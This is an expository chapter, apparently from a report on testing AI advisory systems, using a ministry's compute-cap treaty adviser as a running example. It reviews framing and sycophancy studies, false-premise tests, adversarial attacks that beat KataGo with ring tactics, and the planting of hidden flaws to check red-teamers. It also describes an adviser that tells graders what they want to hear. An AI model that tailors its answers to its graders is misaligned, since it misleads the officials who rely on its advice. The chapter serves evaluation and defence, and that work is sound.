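The ministry gives the adviser a file of documents about one state and asks how likely the state is to exceed the cap by 31 December 2027. As in a consistency check, it first repeats the question word for word to measure chance variation. Suppose the answers stay between 28% and 32%. The ministry then makes one change at a time:

| Change | Right response | Adviser's answer |
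|---|---|---|
| Documents in reverse order | None | 31% |
| Official says they expect a breach | None | 44% |
| Official says they expect compliance | None | 21% |
| New fact: the state has repainted its embassies | None | 30% |
| New fact: the state has bought enough chips to double its capacity | Up | 47% |
| New fact: a fire has destroyed the state's largest computing site | Down | 33% |

The official's opinion moves this adviser's answer by up to 14 points, while losing the main computing site moves it by 3 points in the wrong direction. The sentence about the embassy paint is a control. If it had also raised the estimate, the rise after the chip purchase might have been a reaction to any added sentence.

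Specialists should write down which way each fact ought to move the adviser's answer before anyone sees those answers, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any movement afterwards. They should leave out facts that could point either way, such as a state inviting inspectors, which may be honest or may be confident that they will find nothing. Specialists can often agree on a direction when they can't agree on a probability, so the test works on questions whose right answer nobody knows. The bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues relied on the same idea.

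The most useful facts to change are important ones that graders tend to overlook. If the analysts who rated the adviser paid attention to speeches and rarely checked electricity supplies, an adviser that only pleases graders will probably react to a hostile speech and ignore a power cut at the main site.

### Gains, losses and other equivalent wordings

A programme that is certain to save exactly 200 of 600 people also lets the other 400 die. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people tend to choose such a programme when they read about the lives saved, and to gamble on saving everyone when they read about the deaths.

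*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested whether AI models do the same, and whether reading more about the options helps. Six models made 11,519 choices between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios (a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire). Seven information cards covered matters such as cost, timing and reliability, and a model could open up to a set number of them before choosing. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

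| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed a large gap. With cards, the gap was usually smaller, but it was clearly under ten points, the researchers' threshold for a difference too small to matter, in only two of the 18 results. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to framing. Most of the cards listed drawbacks of the gamble, which gave the models a reason to avoid it under either wording, and the runs without cards used a different prompt format.

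The exact sentences also mattered. When the researchers paraphrased a scenario but kept its numbers and its gain or loss wording, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A ministry that tests only one pair of wordings could therefore get a very misleading result.

These were choices between gambles, but the ministry wants advice. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise another 2026 study, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, which described the same probability as either a gain or a loss in high-stakes requests for advice. Across seven models, this changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common.

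The largest study by number of models, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), gave 82 models a voting puzzle in which everyone alive must choose A or B. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B die if they are in the minority. One version opens with the guarantee that choosing A means survival and then warns about B. The other explains that if most people choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%.

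This result is strong evidence that wording affects choices, but weaker evidence that the models made a mistake. The rules are the same in both versions, but the best choice depends on what other people will do. A reader who assumes that everyone else saw the same text could reasonably expect more of them to choose B when it mentions everyone surviving. The compute-cap question does not have this problem, because the state's behaviour doesn't depend on how an official words a question to the adviser.

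### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering may be less sensitive to wording. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options, switched between gains and losses, and sometimes asked for an explanation. They also gave the gambles to 360 people.

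Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose the option with the better average payoff, whatever the order. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 chose it much less reliably, and the order strongly affected their choices. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains this difference. Ge and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing.

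However, their test changed more than the wording. "200 saved" and "400 die" describe one outcome, but Ge and colleagues turned money won into money lost, which is a different outcome with a different best choice. An 80% chance of winning 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, which beats a certain 3,500. An 80% chance of losing 5,000 is worse on average than a certain loss of 3,500. The study therefore counts a model as consistent if its choice reverses:

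frame consistency = 1 − average of | *p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss)) |

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option, such as the 80% gamble. A person who follows the usual human pattern, taking the sure thing when winning and gambling when losing, also gets a perfect score of 1. That may be why the people in the study appeared less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, which surprised the researchers.

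The experiment is good evidence that reasoning models work out average payoffs reliably. It doesn't show whether they would treat "saved" and "die" alike, and Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models. It is also unclear how far the result extends to questions of judgment, which arithmetic cannot settle. Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, which is closer to the evidence a ministry has. The leading reasoning models then changed only moderately, but most of the smaller open ones moved well away from the choice with the best average payoff.

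### Leading questions and stated opinions

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote dozens of questions about each of 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one case, somebody wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The correct category is courts. Every version keeps the facts of the case the same, but some ask whether it is a courts question, and others ask whether it is a consumer question or add a remark about the customer's dissatisfaction.

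On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, the nine open models were right 55–62% of the time. Naming the right answer in the question raised their accuracy to 70–90%. Naming a wrong one lowered it for seven of the nine models, and the range across all nine was 48–62%.

The researchers also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. On yes-or-no questions, no model did so for any case. This is unsurprising, because each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions and the models' average accuracy was only 52–61%, where guessing gives 50%. The multiple-choice result is more informative. Each case had about 33 versions, and the best model, Phi-4, got every version right in 35% of cases, which would almost never happen if its errors fell at random. Its answers were apparently stable on some cases and easy to sway on others, so a tester should look for the kinds of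 case on which an adviser is easily swayed. All nine models had to answer in a few words, with no room to reason.

Kim and colleagues distinguish this effect from sycophancy. A model may accept a false assumption in a question and reason from it even if it has no tendency to agree with people. In a sycophancy test, the user expresses an opinion, either before asking a neutral question or by objecting to the model's answer without offering new evidence.

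The tester should always test opposite opinions from the user. If the official only says that a breach is likely, and a breach is likely, an adviser that agrees with everyone looks well informed. In the earlier table, the adviser answers 44% to an official who expects a breach and 21% to one who expects compliance. The 23-point difference measures how far the adviser follows the user, and the ministry can calculate it without knowing the right probability. The test changes only what the user thinks, so it can't show how the adviser would respond if it believed its grader rewarded something else.

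Opinions can also come from third parties. In a hiring test, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that the note "Recommended by CEO" reduced the accuracy of models' choices by 5.5% to 42%, while a note that the candidate already had an offer from Nvidia did not reduce it. Irrelevant messages reduced accuracy by 9% to 29%, so details that don't seem persuasive can also distort an answer.

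### When a wording carries information

An AI system should sometimes take an opinion into account, because the person giving it may have information the system lacks. A chief executive may know something about a candidate that isn't in the file, and an official who expects a breach may have read a secret report.

Suppose the documents support a 30% chance of a breach. An analyst with independent sources predicts a breach in 60% of the cases where one follows and 40% of the cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, so a predicted breach should raise the probability from 30% to about 39%. If the analyst predicts compliance, the probability should fall to about 22%. An adviser whose estimate differed by 17 points between the two predictions would be using the evidence correctly. If the analyst had read only the documents the adviser already has, the prediction would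 add little, and most of that difference would be a fault.

Small differences in wording can carry information too. Asking whether a state will *still* be under the cap in December implies that it is under the cap now. In the disease scenario, "200 people are saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, while "400 people will die" does. Chandramouli and Gernand raise this possibility, and it matters for their results because nearly all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after the models read cards came from the version about deaths. Without the disease scenario, their gaps were at most 3 points.

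A tester can remove the ambiguity by telling the adviser where the opinion came from. If the official explains that a coin toss decided which view to present in a training exercise, the view is not evidence about the state, and the adviser's answer should not change.

### Steady answers that ignore the facts

Making a system less sensitive to wording can hide a lack of judgment. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested eight models on questions about social stereotypes. Each question described two people but left out the information needed to choose between them, so the right answer was always "unknown". The models showed about twice as much bias when the question was negative (who is bad at something) as when it was neutral or positive. The researchers then had the models consider the opposite wording, write themselves guidelines on fairness and revise their answers. This cut the difference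 between wordings by 92% on average.

But a system that answered "unknown" every time would get a perfect score on those questions. The question set, called BBQ, also has versions with enough clues to identify the right person. Together, the two versions make a paired test, because a system with real judgment should answer "unknown" without the clues and name the right person when it has them.

Business advice is a larger example. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina, 2026) summarises a study that Levina, Angelo Romasanta and Llewellyn Thomas published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March. They call a model's advice *trendslop* when it recommends whatever is fashionable in management instead of what suits the company.

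Researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). Each model had to choose between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace or assist workers. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists seven such choices and says the researchers varied the wording and the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates.

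The models kept recommending the same thing on most of the choices. They preferred long-term plans, distinctive products over low prices, and assisting workers over replacing them. Rewording the question often made little difference, and detailed descriptions of the company reduced the preferences only modestly. A tester who changed only the wording would have considered the advice stable and counted that as a strength.

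The researchers expected advice based on each company's situation to vary, so they treated the lack of variety as a sign of bias. But if most companies would do better with distinctive products than with low prices, a good consultant would recommend distinctive products most of the time. The preference for long-term plans is harder to defend, because the models showed it even where short-term measures might decide whether the company survived. A stronger test would use pairs of companies for which specialists had agreed on opposite answers beforehand, such as one with six weeks of cash left and one with ten years of reserves.

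*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports some contrary evidence from a pilot study of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four strategic choices. When the prompt described a specific organisation, GPT-4o reversed its usual recommendation and gave a direct answer 98% of the time, up from 72%. The study's 240 runs covered three kinds of prompt, which left only about ten runs for each combination of model, choice and prompt. Still, it suggests that a model may ignore a vague label like "start-up" but respond to a fuller description, so the ministry should test the adviser with the kind of file its officials supply.

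Romasanta's team traces the preferences to the models' training text, in which words like "augmentation" have pleasant associations. If that is right, a system can fail the second half of a paired test without any influence from graders. The test shows that the answers don't follow the facts, but it doesn't show why.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Psychologists faced the same problem with human experts whose work has no answer key, such as magistrates and film critics. In 2003 David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index that combines both halves of the test, now known as the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau or CWS index:

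CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) explains how to calculate the score. The tester presents several cases, each more than once. Discrimination is the variation between the average answers to different cases, and inconsistency is the variation among repeated answers to the same case. The score is high when answers differ from case to case but change little when the same case is repeated.

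Suppose the ministry asks three advisers about three states, wording each question in two ways. The answers are probabilities of a breach, in percent:

| Adviser | Oversized site already running | Medium-sized site under construction | No access to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80 | 50, 60 | 15, 5 |
| B | 61, 59 | 63, 61 | 57, 59 |
| C | 15, 5 | 50, 60 | 90, 80 |

A's averages for the three states are 85, 55 and 10, and its overall average is 50. The calculation has three steps:

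- **Discrimination:** square each state's distance from the overall average and add the squares (35² + 5² + 40² = 2,850). Multiply by the two wordings and divide by the number of states minus one, which gives 2,850 again.
- **Inconsistency:** each of the six answers is 5 points from its state's average, so the squares add up to 150. Divide by the number of answers minus the number of states (6 − 3 = 3), which gives 50.
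- **Index:** 2,850 / 50 = 57.

For B, the same steps give 8 / 2 = 4. B is much less sensitive to wording than A and would easily win a framing test, but it tells the ministry almost nothing about which state to worry about. Its score of 4 is weak evidence that its answers depend on the state at all. With so few answers, and assuming normally distributed variation, an adviser whose answers had nothing to do with the state would score above 9.5 about one time in 20.

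The ratio can also mislead. If B's answers to the two wordings differed by 0.2 points instead of 2, its index would rise to 400, far above A's, even though it would still put every state at about 60%. The ministry should therefore look at discrimination and inconsistency separately, as well as at their ratio.

Weiss and colleagues checked the index on tasks with known right answers. They ranked 20 students at mental arithmetic and 12 golfers at putting, once by the index and once by accuracy. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, so the index gave some information about skill but could not replace measuring skill directly. Earlier studies in medicine, auditing and personnel selection found that experts scored higher than novices. But in the first study in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found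 no relationship between pilots' flight experience and their scores.

Lee (2012) points out that asking people the same questions repeatedly takes a lot of time. This is a smaller obstacle with an AI system, which can answer each question in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.

### Stable but wrong rules

Adviser C's index is 57, the same as A's. C gives its highest probability to the state that cannot buy chips and its lowest to the state already running an oversized site, perhaps because it judges states by their speeches. The index measures only how the answers are spread, not which state gets which answer. Weiss and colleagues therefore describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good judgment.

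Changing a fact can expose C. If the ministry adds that the state without chips has found a supplier, the probability should rise, but an adviser that follows only speeches won't change its answer. The test works only if someone thinks to change that fact. A tester who shares the analysts' interest in speeches might change only the speeches, see the answers move as expected, and pass an adviser that overlooks the same facts as its graders.

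An adviser can also respond correctly to every change in the facts and still give estimates that are far off. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of a breach, rising to 20% after a suspicious chip purchase, an adviser that says 60% and then 75%, however the question is worded, passes both halves of the test. As with consistency checks, only comparing the adviser's estimates with outcomes can expose this error.

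## Trying unfamiliar and adversarial cases

The analysts who rated the compute-cap adviser read thousands of pages about one kind of treaty. The ministry can use *out-of-distribution cases*, which differ from those the developers used to train and grade the adviser, to test whether it has learned why states break such treaties or only what analysts like to read. If it has learned why, it should cope when the terms change. Otherwise, it will probably keep writing what the analysts liked.

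Testers can find unfamiliar and adversarial cases by sampling or by searching. In sampling, the tester defines a population of unfamiliar cases, draws some at random and counts the failures to estimate how often the system fails on cases of that sort. In an adversarial search, the tester hunts for failures and uses each answer to choose the next question. A search can prove that a bad failure exists, but it can't measure how common such failures are. If 10,000 questions in a search turn up 40 mistakes, 0.4% is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the tester picked the questions for their chance of causing mistakes.

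### Choosing a change that matters

A useful change to a case makes the right answer differ from the answer graders used to like. Giving the state an invented name makes the case new but no harder. Suppose states have nearly always broken the old treaty by building large sites, so the analysts came to favour pages about satellite pictures. A new treaty also counts computing power that a state's companies rent abroad. A state with no large sites can now exceed the cap, and the evidence will be in rental contracts. An adviser that works from the new definition will look for those contracts, while one that repeats the old pattern will report that nobody is building anything and give a low probability of a breach.

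The ministry must then confirm that competent people can still judge the case, because otherwise the adviser may have failed only because the case was impossible. It could give the same file to five specialists, who work separately and don't see the adviser's answer, and keep the case if at least four agree on whether the risk is high or low. It should also include familiar cases that the specialists find equally hard, so that difficulty alone can't explain a drop in the adviser's performance. However, this filter removes the questions on which experts disagree, which are often the ones where a ministry most wants advice.

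A system can describe a new rule correctly and still fail to use it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out the laws of invented worlds. In one world, where a single rate of decay governed four very different domains, no model passed every stage in any of the 15 trials. In 23 of 60 predictions, the model got the direction right but the size wrong, typically because it had named the new law and then calculated with a formula from ordinary physics. The compute-cap adviser could similarly quote the new treaty's definition and then base its estimates on the old one, so the ministry should check its numbers as well as its explanation. The sample is small, though, and a system that passes 18% of the time would still fail all 15 trials about one time in 20.

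### Questions with a false premise

Suppose an official asks, "Now that the state has left the treaty, how likely is it to exceed the cap by December 2027?" when the state has not left. A good adviser would point this out before giving a number. Questions like this are easy to write and can be scored without waiting for the outcome. They also test whether a system only pleases its graders, since a rater who shares the mistaken belief may prefer an answer that accepts it.

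Models often go along with false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested a range of models on 350 ordinary open-ended questions about quantum computing and 350 with false premises. GPT-5.2 Pro got 81.4% of the ordinary questions right and 64.9% of the false-premise questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 79.7% and 65.7%. Reasoning helped a little in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026). The reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than non-reasoning models but still left 26–42% of false assumptions unchallenged, and how forcefully the user stated the assumption affected their answers.

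Models seem to have more trouble noticing a flawed premise than responding to it. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on requests for recommendations, 11 models detected a flawed premise only about half the time. When they did detect one, most could usually locate the flaw and respond sensibly.

An adviser that objected to every question would get a perfect score on flawed questions, so the test needs sound ones too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports results on both kinds for a small model that runs on people's own devices. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and wrongly refused 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

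Systems handle hints better when they can check the answer themselves. *SemVerBench* (2026) added tentative hints to 61 hard questions about software versions. A wrong hint typically changed no more than two answers, while a correct one raised a Claude Sonnet model's score from 67% to 97%. The ministry should therefore test the adviser both with premises that its documents contradict and with premises that it can doubt but not check.

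When the adviser accepts the false premise that the state has left the treaty, the ministry should ask in a new session whether the state has left. If the adviser says no, it had the fact and didn't use it, perhaps because raters dislike being corrected. If it says yes, the simpler explanation is that it lacked the fact. Asking a system whether a question is sound is less reliable. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which used real questions from Reddit, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84.

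### Explaining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied a similar gap between knowing a concept and using it. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, a correct definition doesn't guarantee that it can do the same. They call this apparent understanding *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

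"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. The "potemkin rates", which measure how often they failed, were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classification rate is doubled so that guessing scores 1, so the models misclassified about 28% of examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a missing line of a poem with one that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

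The online critique *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects to the doubling and halves all three rates to correct it. That goes too far, since Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification scores. Its more serious objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study measured no human error rate, so nobody knows how unusual 28% is. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Each example is persuasive, but they don't establish the human error rate.

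Another part of the study depends less on human comparison. The researchers had each model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate session. With the same kind of doubling undone, GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini under 2%. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models wrote questions, answered them and graded their own answers, with errors of about 33% against 23%. The researchers don't explain why.

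Nobody had published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models by early December, but related tests still find gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models identify what a character knows or believes with how well they use that to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one set of questions, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the second task. The largest gap was for a Llama model, which scored 99.4% on the first task and 27.5% on the second. On another set, the gap was at most 8.5 points. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model, with reasoning switched off, were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Opus.

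*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes the word "illusion". It argues that a model may have several real abilities that are less connected than they would be in a person. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but studies of its internal workings show that it used a different method. On either view, a good definition of "material breach" is weak evidence that the adviser can recognise one. The ministry should have the adviser classify a dozen invented incidents on which specialists agree, then alter one so that it is no longer a breach.

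### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

Even a long record of accurate predictions may not reveal what a system has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted orbits almost perfectly in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their shapes before Isaac Newton found the force that explains those shapes and much else. The researchers wanted to know whether their model had learned that force.

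The *inductive bias probe* trains the model further on a small amount of data from a new task and examines how it fills in the rest. A model that has learned about forces should need only a few examples to predict them, but this one predicted them badly. When the researchers fitted equations to its predictions for five groups of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none like Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on a planet's mass and not on its distance from the sun. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, they got the correct law every time.

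For simpler settings, such as board games, the probe produces two scores, calculated over many small invented tasks:

- respecting the state = share of input pairs with the *same* underlying state that get the same prediction
- distinguishing states = 1 − share of input pairs with *different* underlying states that get the same prediction

In a paired test, an adviser should give the same advice when only irrelevant details change and different advice when relevant facts change. Similarly, a model of a board game should treat identical positions alike and tell different ones apart. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of model on transcripts of Othello games. The models' preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. But the transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart, while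 an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same moves. They had kept the information their training task required and lost other information about the board. An adviser trained on ratings could likewise disregard facts that raters ignore.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to the way Vafa's team set up the training. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned Newtonian forces. These results show that transformers can learn the right law, but they also strengthen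 the original warning, because a model can predict orbits well by continuing a curve without using the force that produces it.

The full probe needs a known underlying law, which treaties don't have, but the ministry can use the idea on a small scale. It could show the adviser three worked examples of how many months a state would need to reach the cap at its current rate of chip purchases, without stating the formula, and ask for the same figure for five other states. The answers are simple arithmetic on facts in the file. If the adviser can't produce them, its breach forecasts probably don't rest on those facts. If it can, it is able to use the facts but may still ignore them when it forecasts.

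### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Some of these failures may already be out of date. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The system must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The designers first tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them, the check that the potemkin study lacked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, two of the three models that failed the invented-physics test.

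Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. With that harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The 99.9% came from a harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. With this second harness and a slightly different setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels.

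The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes its title from that difference, but the title overstates the case. OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in an earlier dispute over another OpenAI model, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer as fair but ruled out software built for the benchmark. The lower score, 62.7%, is still an enormous improvement on 0.43%. It is better for comparing companies on equal terms, while the higher score is better for predicting how Astra will perform for customers who use those features.

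The choice of harness greatly affected Astra's score. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the other harness, it never fell below 96.7%. The ministry should therefore test the adviser with the same memory and settings that its officials will use, and record them next to the score.

Astra's result is strong evidence that a current system can work out unfamiliar rules for itself, but much weaker evidence of judgment about treaties. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Winning them doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A vendor could build the compute-cap adviser on Astra, train it on analysts' ratings, and end up with a system that masters new games but still tells analysts what they expect to hear about cabinets.

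### Searching for failures in Go

In all of the tests above, the tester decides in advance what to ask. The best-known adversarial searches come from the board game Go, where AI systems had been far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available system. They trained a second system, the *adversary*, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. It faced stronger opponents as it improved.

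The adversary first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, they trained a new adversary, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Both adversaries were weak enough at Go to lose to human amateurs. Human experts could copy the ring attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

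KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the improved versions and also built their own defence over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. The table shows how often the attackers won. The third column gives the number of positions KataGo searched before each move, and 64 were enough to make it superhuman.

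| KataGo version | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Early pass | None | 99.9% |
| 2022, early passing blocked | Ring | None | 100% |
| 2022, early passing blocked | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
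| May 2024, with further training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had already faced. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, could still beat it. Tseng's team also built a professional-level Go system on a different kind of network, and it was vulnerable to ring attacks too.

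KataGo was truly strong at Go, but it had a blind spot that a beginner could learn to avoid. It learned from who won its games, and winning is the true goal in Go, so the blind spot didn't come from pleasing a grader. Tseng's team suspects that playing only against copies of itself gave KataGo too little variety of experience. A single spectacular failure therefore doesn't prove that the compute-cap adviser is hollow. Suppose a determined search would find such a failure in 95% of sound advisers and 99% of hollow ones. The likelihood ratio for finding a failure is then 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96, which barely changes the ministry's opinion.

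The pattern of failures is more informative. If most failures involve one odd arrangement of facts, but the adviser does well on a random sample, the adviser probably has a blind spot. If the failures occur across many subjects, and each wrong answer is the one analysts would have expected, the ministry has good reason to suspect that the adviser is following its graders.

A blind spot in a sound adviser can still be dangerous if someone wants to exploit it. The Go attackers only needed to query a copy of the system. A state that bought the same adviser could test drafts of its own treaty declaration until one produced a low estimated chance of a breach.

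### Running a search on the adviser

The ministry can look for such weaknesses before another state does. It can start with cases on which specialists have agreed and have a language model write variations. It can then search the variations, as Fluri and colleagues searched chess positions, for the largest gaps between the adviser's answers and the specialists'.

A variation may change the facts enough to make the specialists' original answer wrong, and a search for large disagreements will collect those cases. This is Goodhart's law again, with the specialists' old answer as the flawed measure. New specialists who haven't seen the adviser's answers should therefore judge every remaining case. Similarly, Tseng's team wanted their Go system never to lose through a blunder that a human wouldn't make, so mistakes that anyone might have made didn't count.

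If the vendor then fixes the faults, rerunning the old cases proves little, as the nine rounds in Go showed. The ministry needs a new search, preferably by people who don't know what the previous one found.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the ministry draws 300 unfamiliar cases at random, and the adviser gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

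*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Random cases, no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One failure in the 300 would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The limit is also valid only if the ministry notices every failure. If its reviewers catch only half of them, the limit for a clean result doubles to about 2%. The limit applies only to the population the cases came from. If a language model wrote them all, the ministry has learned only how the adviser handles the kind of case that model tends to write.

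A directed search that tries 300 cases and finds no failures doesn't support such a limit, because the cases are not a random sample and the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. A low failure rate on random cases doesn't protect much against an opponent who chooses the case. The ring attack would hardly ever come up in KataGo's ordinary games, yet the adversary won 95.7% of the time.

The ministry should instead report how hard it searched, as the Go researchers did when they reported each attacker's computing power as a share of the defender's. It should state who searched and for how long, how many questions they asked, where they started, and whether they could see the adviser's reasoning. To check whether the searchers can find faults at all, the ministry could ask the vendor to train some copies of the adviser with hidden flaws, such as always trusting a state that invites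 inspectors, and give those copies to the same team. If the team finds the planted flaw in nine copies out of ten, its failure to find one in the real adviser is reassuring, at least about flaws of that kind, but if it finds the flaw in only two, that failure means very little.

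## Comparing the system with experts under blind conditions

When an official asks the compute-cap adviser how to respond to a suspicious chip shipment, there will be no outcome to score. The practical test is to put the same question to an experienced analyst and have other specialists decide whose advice is better. In a *blind* comparison, the specialists don't know which advice came from the AI system, so they can't mark it down because a machine wrote it, or up because they expect machines to be thorough. Since the ministry has only the specialists' opinions to go on, rather than outcomes as in the comparisons with superforecasters, it also needs to know how good those opinions are.

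### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the ministry picks 60 case files. For each one, an analyst and the adviser each write a page of advice, and outside specialists rate both pages.

Both sides need the same documents and instructions. If the adviser can search the web, the analyst should be able to as well. They also need the same template, say 500 words with the recommendation at the top, because differences in length and layout can reveal the source and affect the ratings. The ministry should hand out the template beforehand, because an editor who shortens the pages afterwards could remove one side's best argument.

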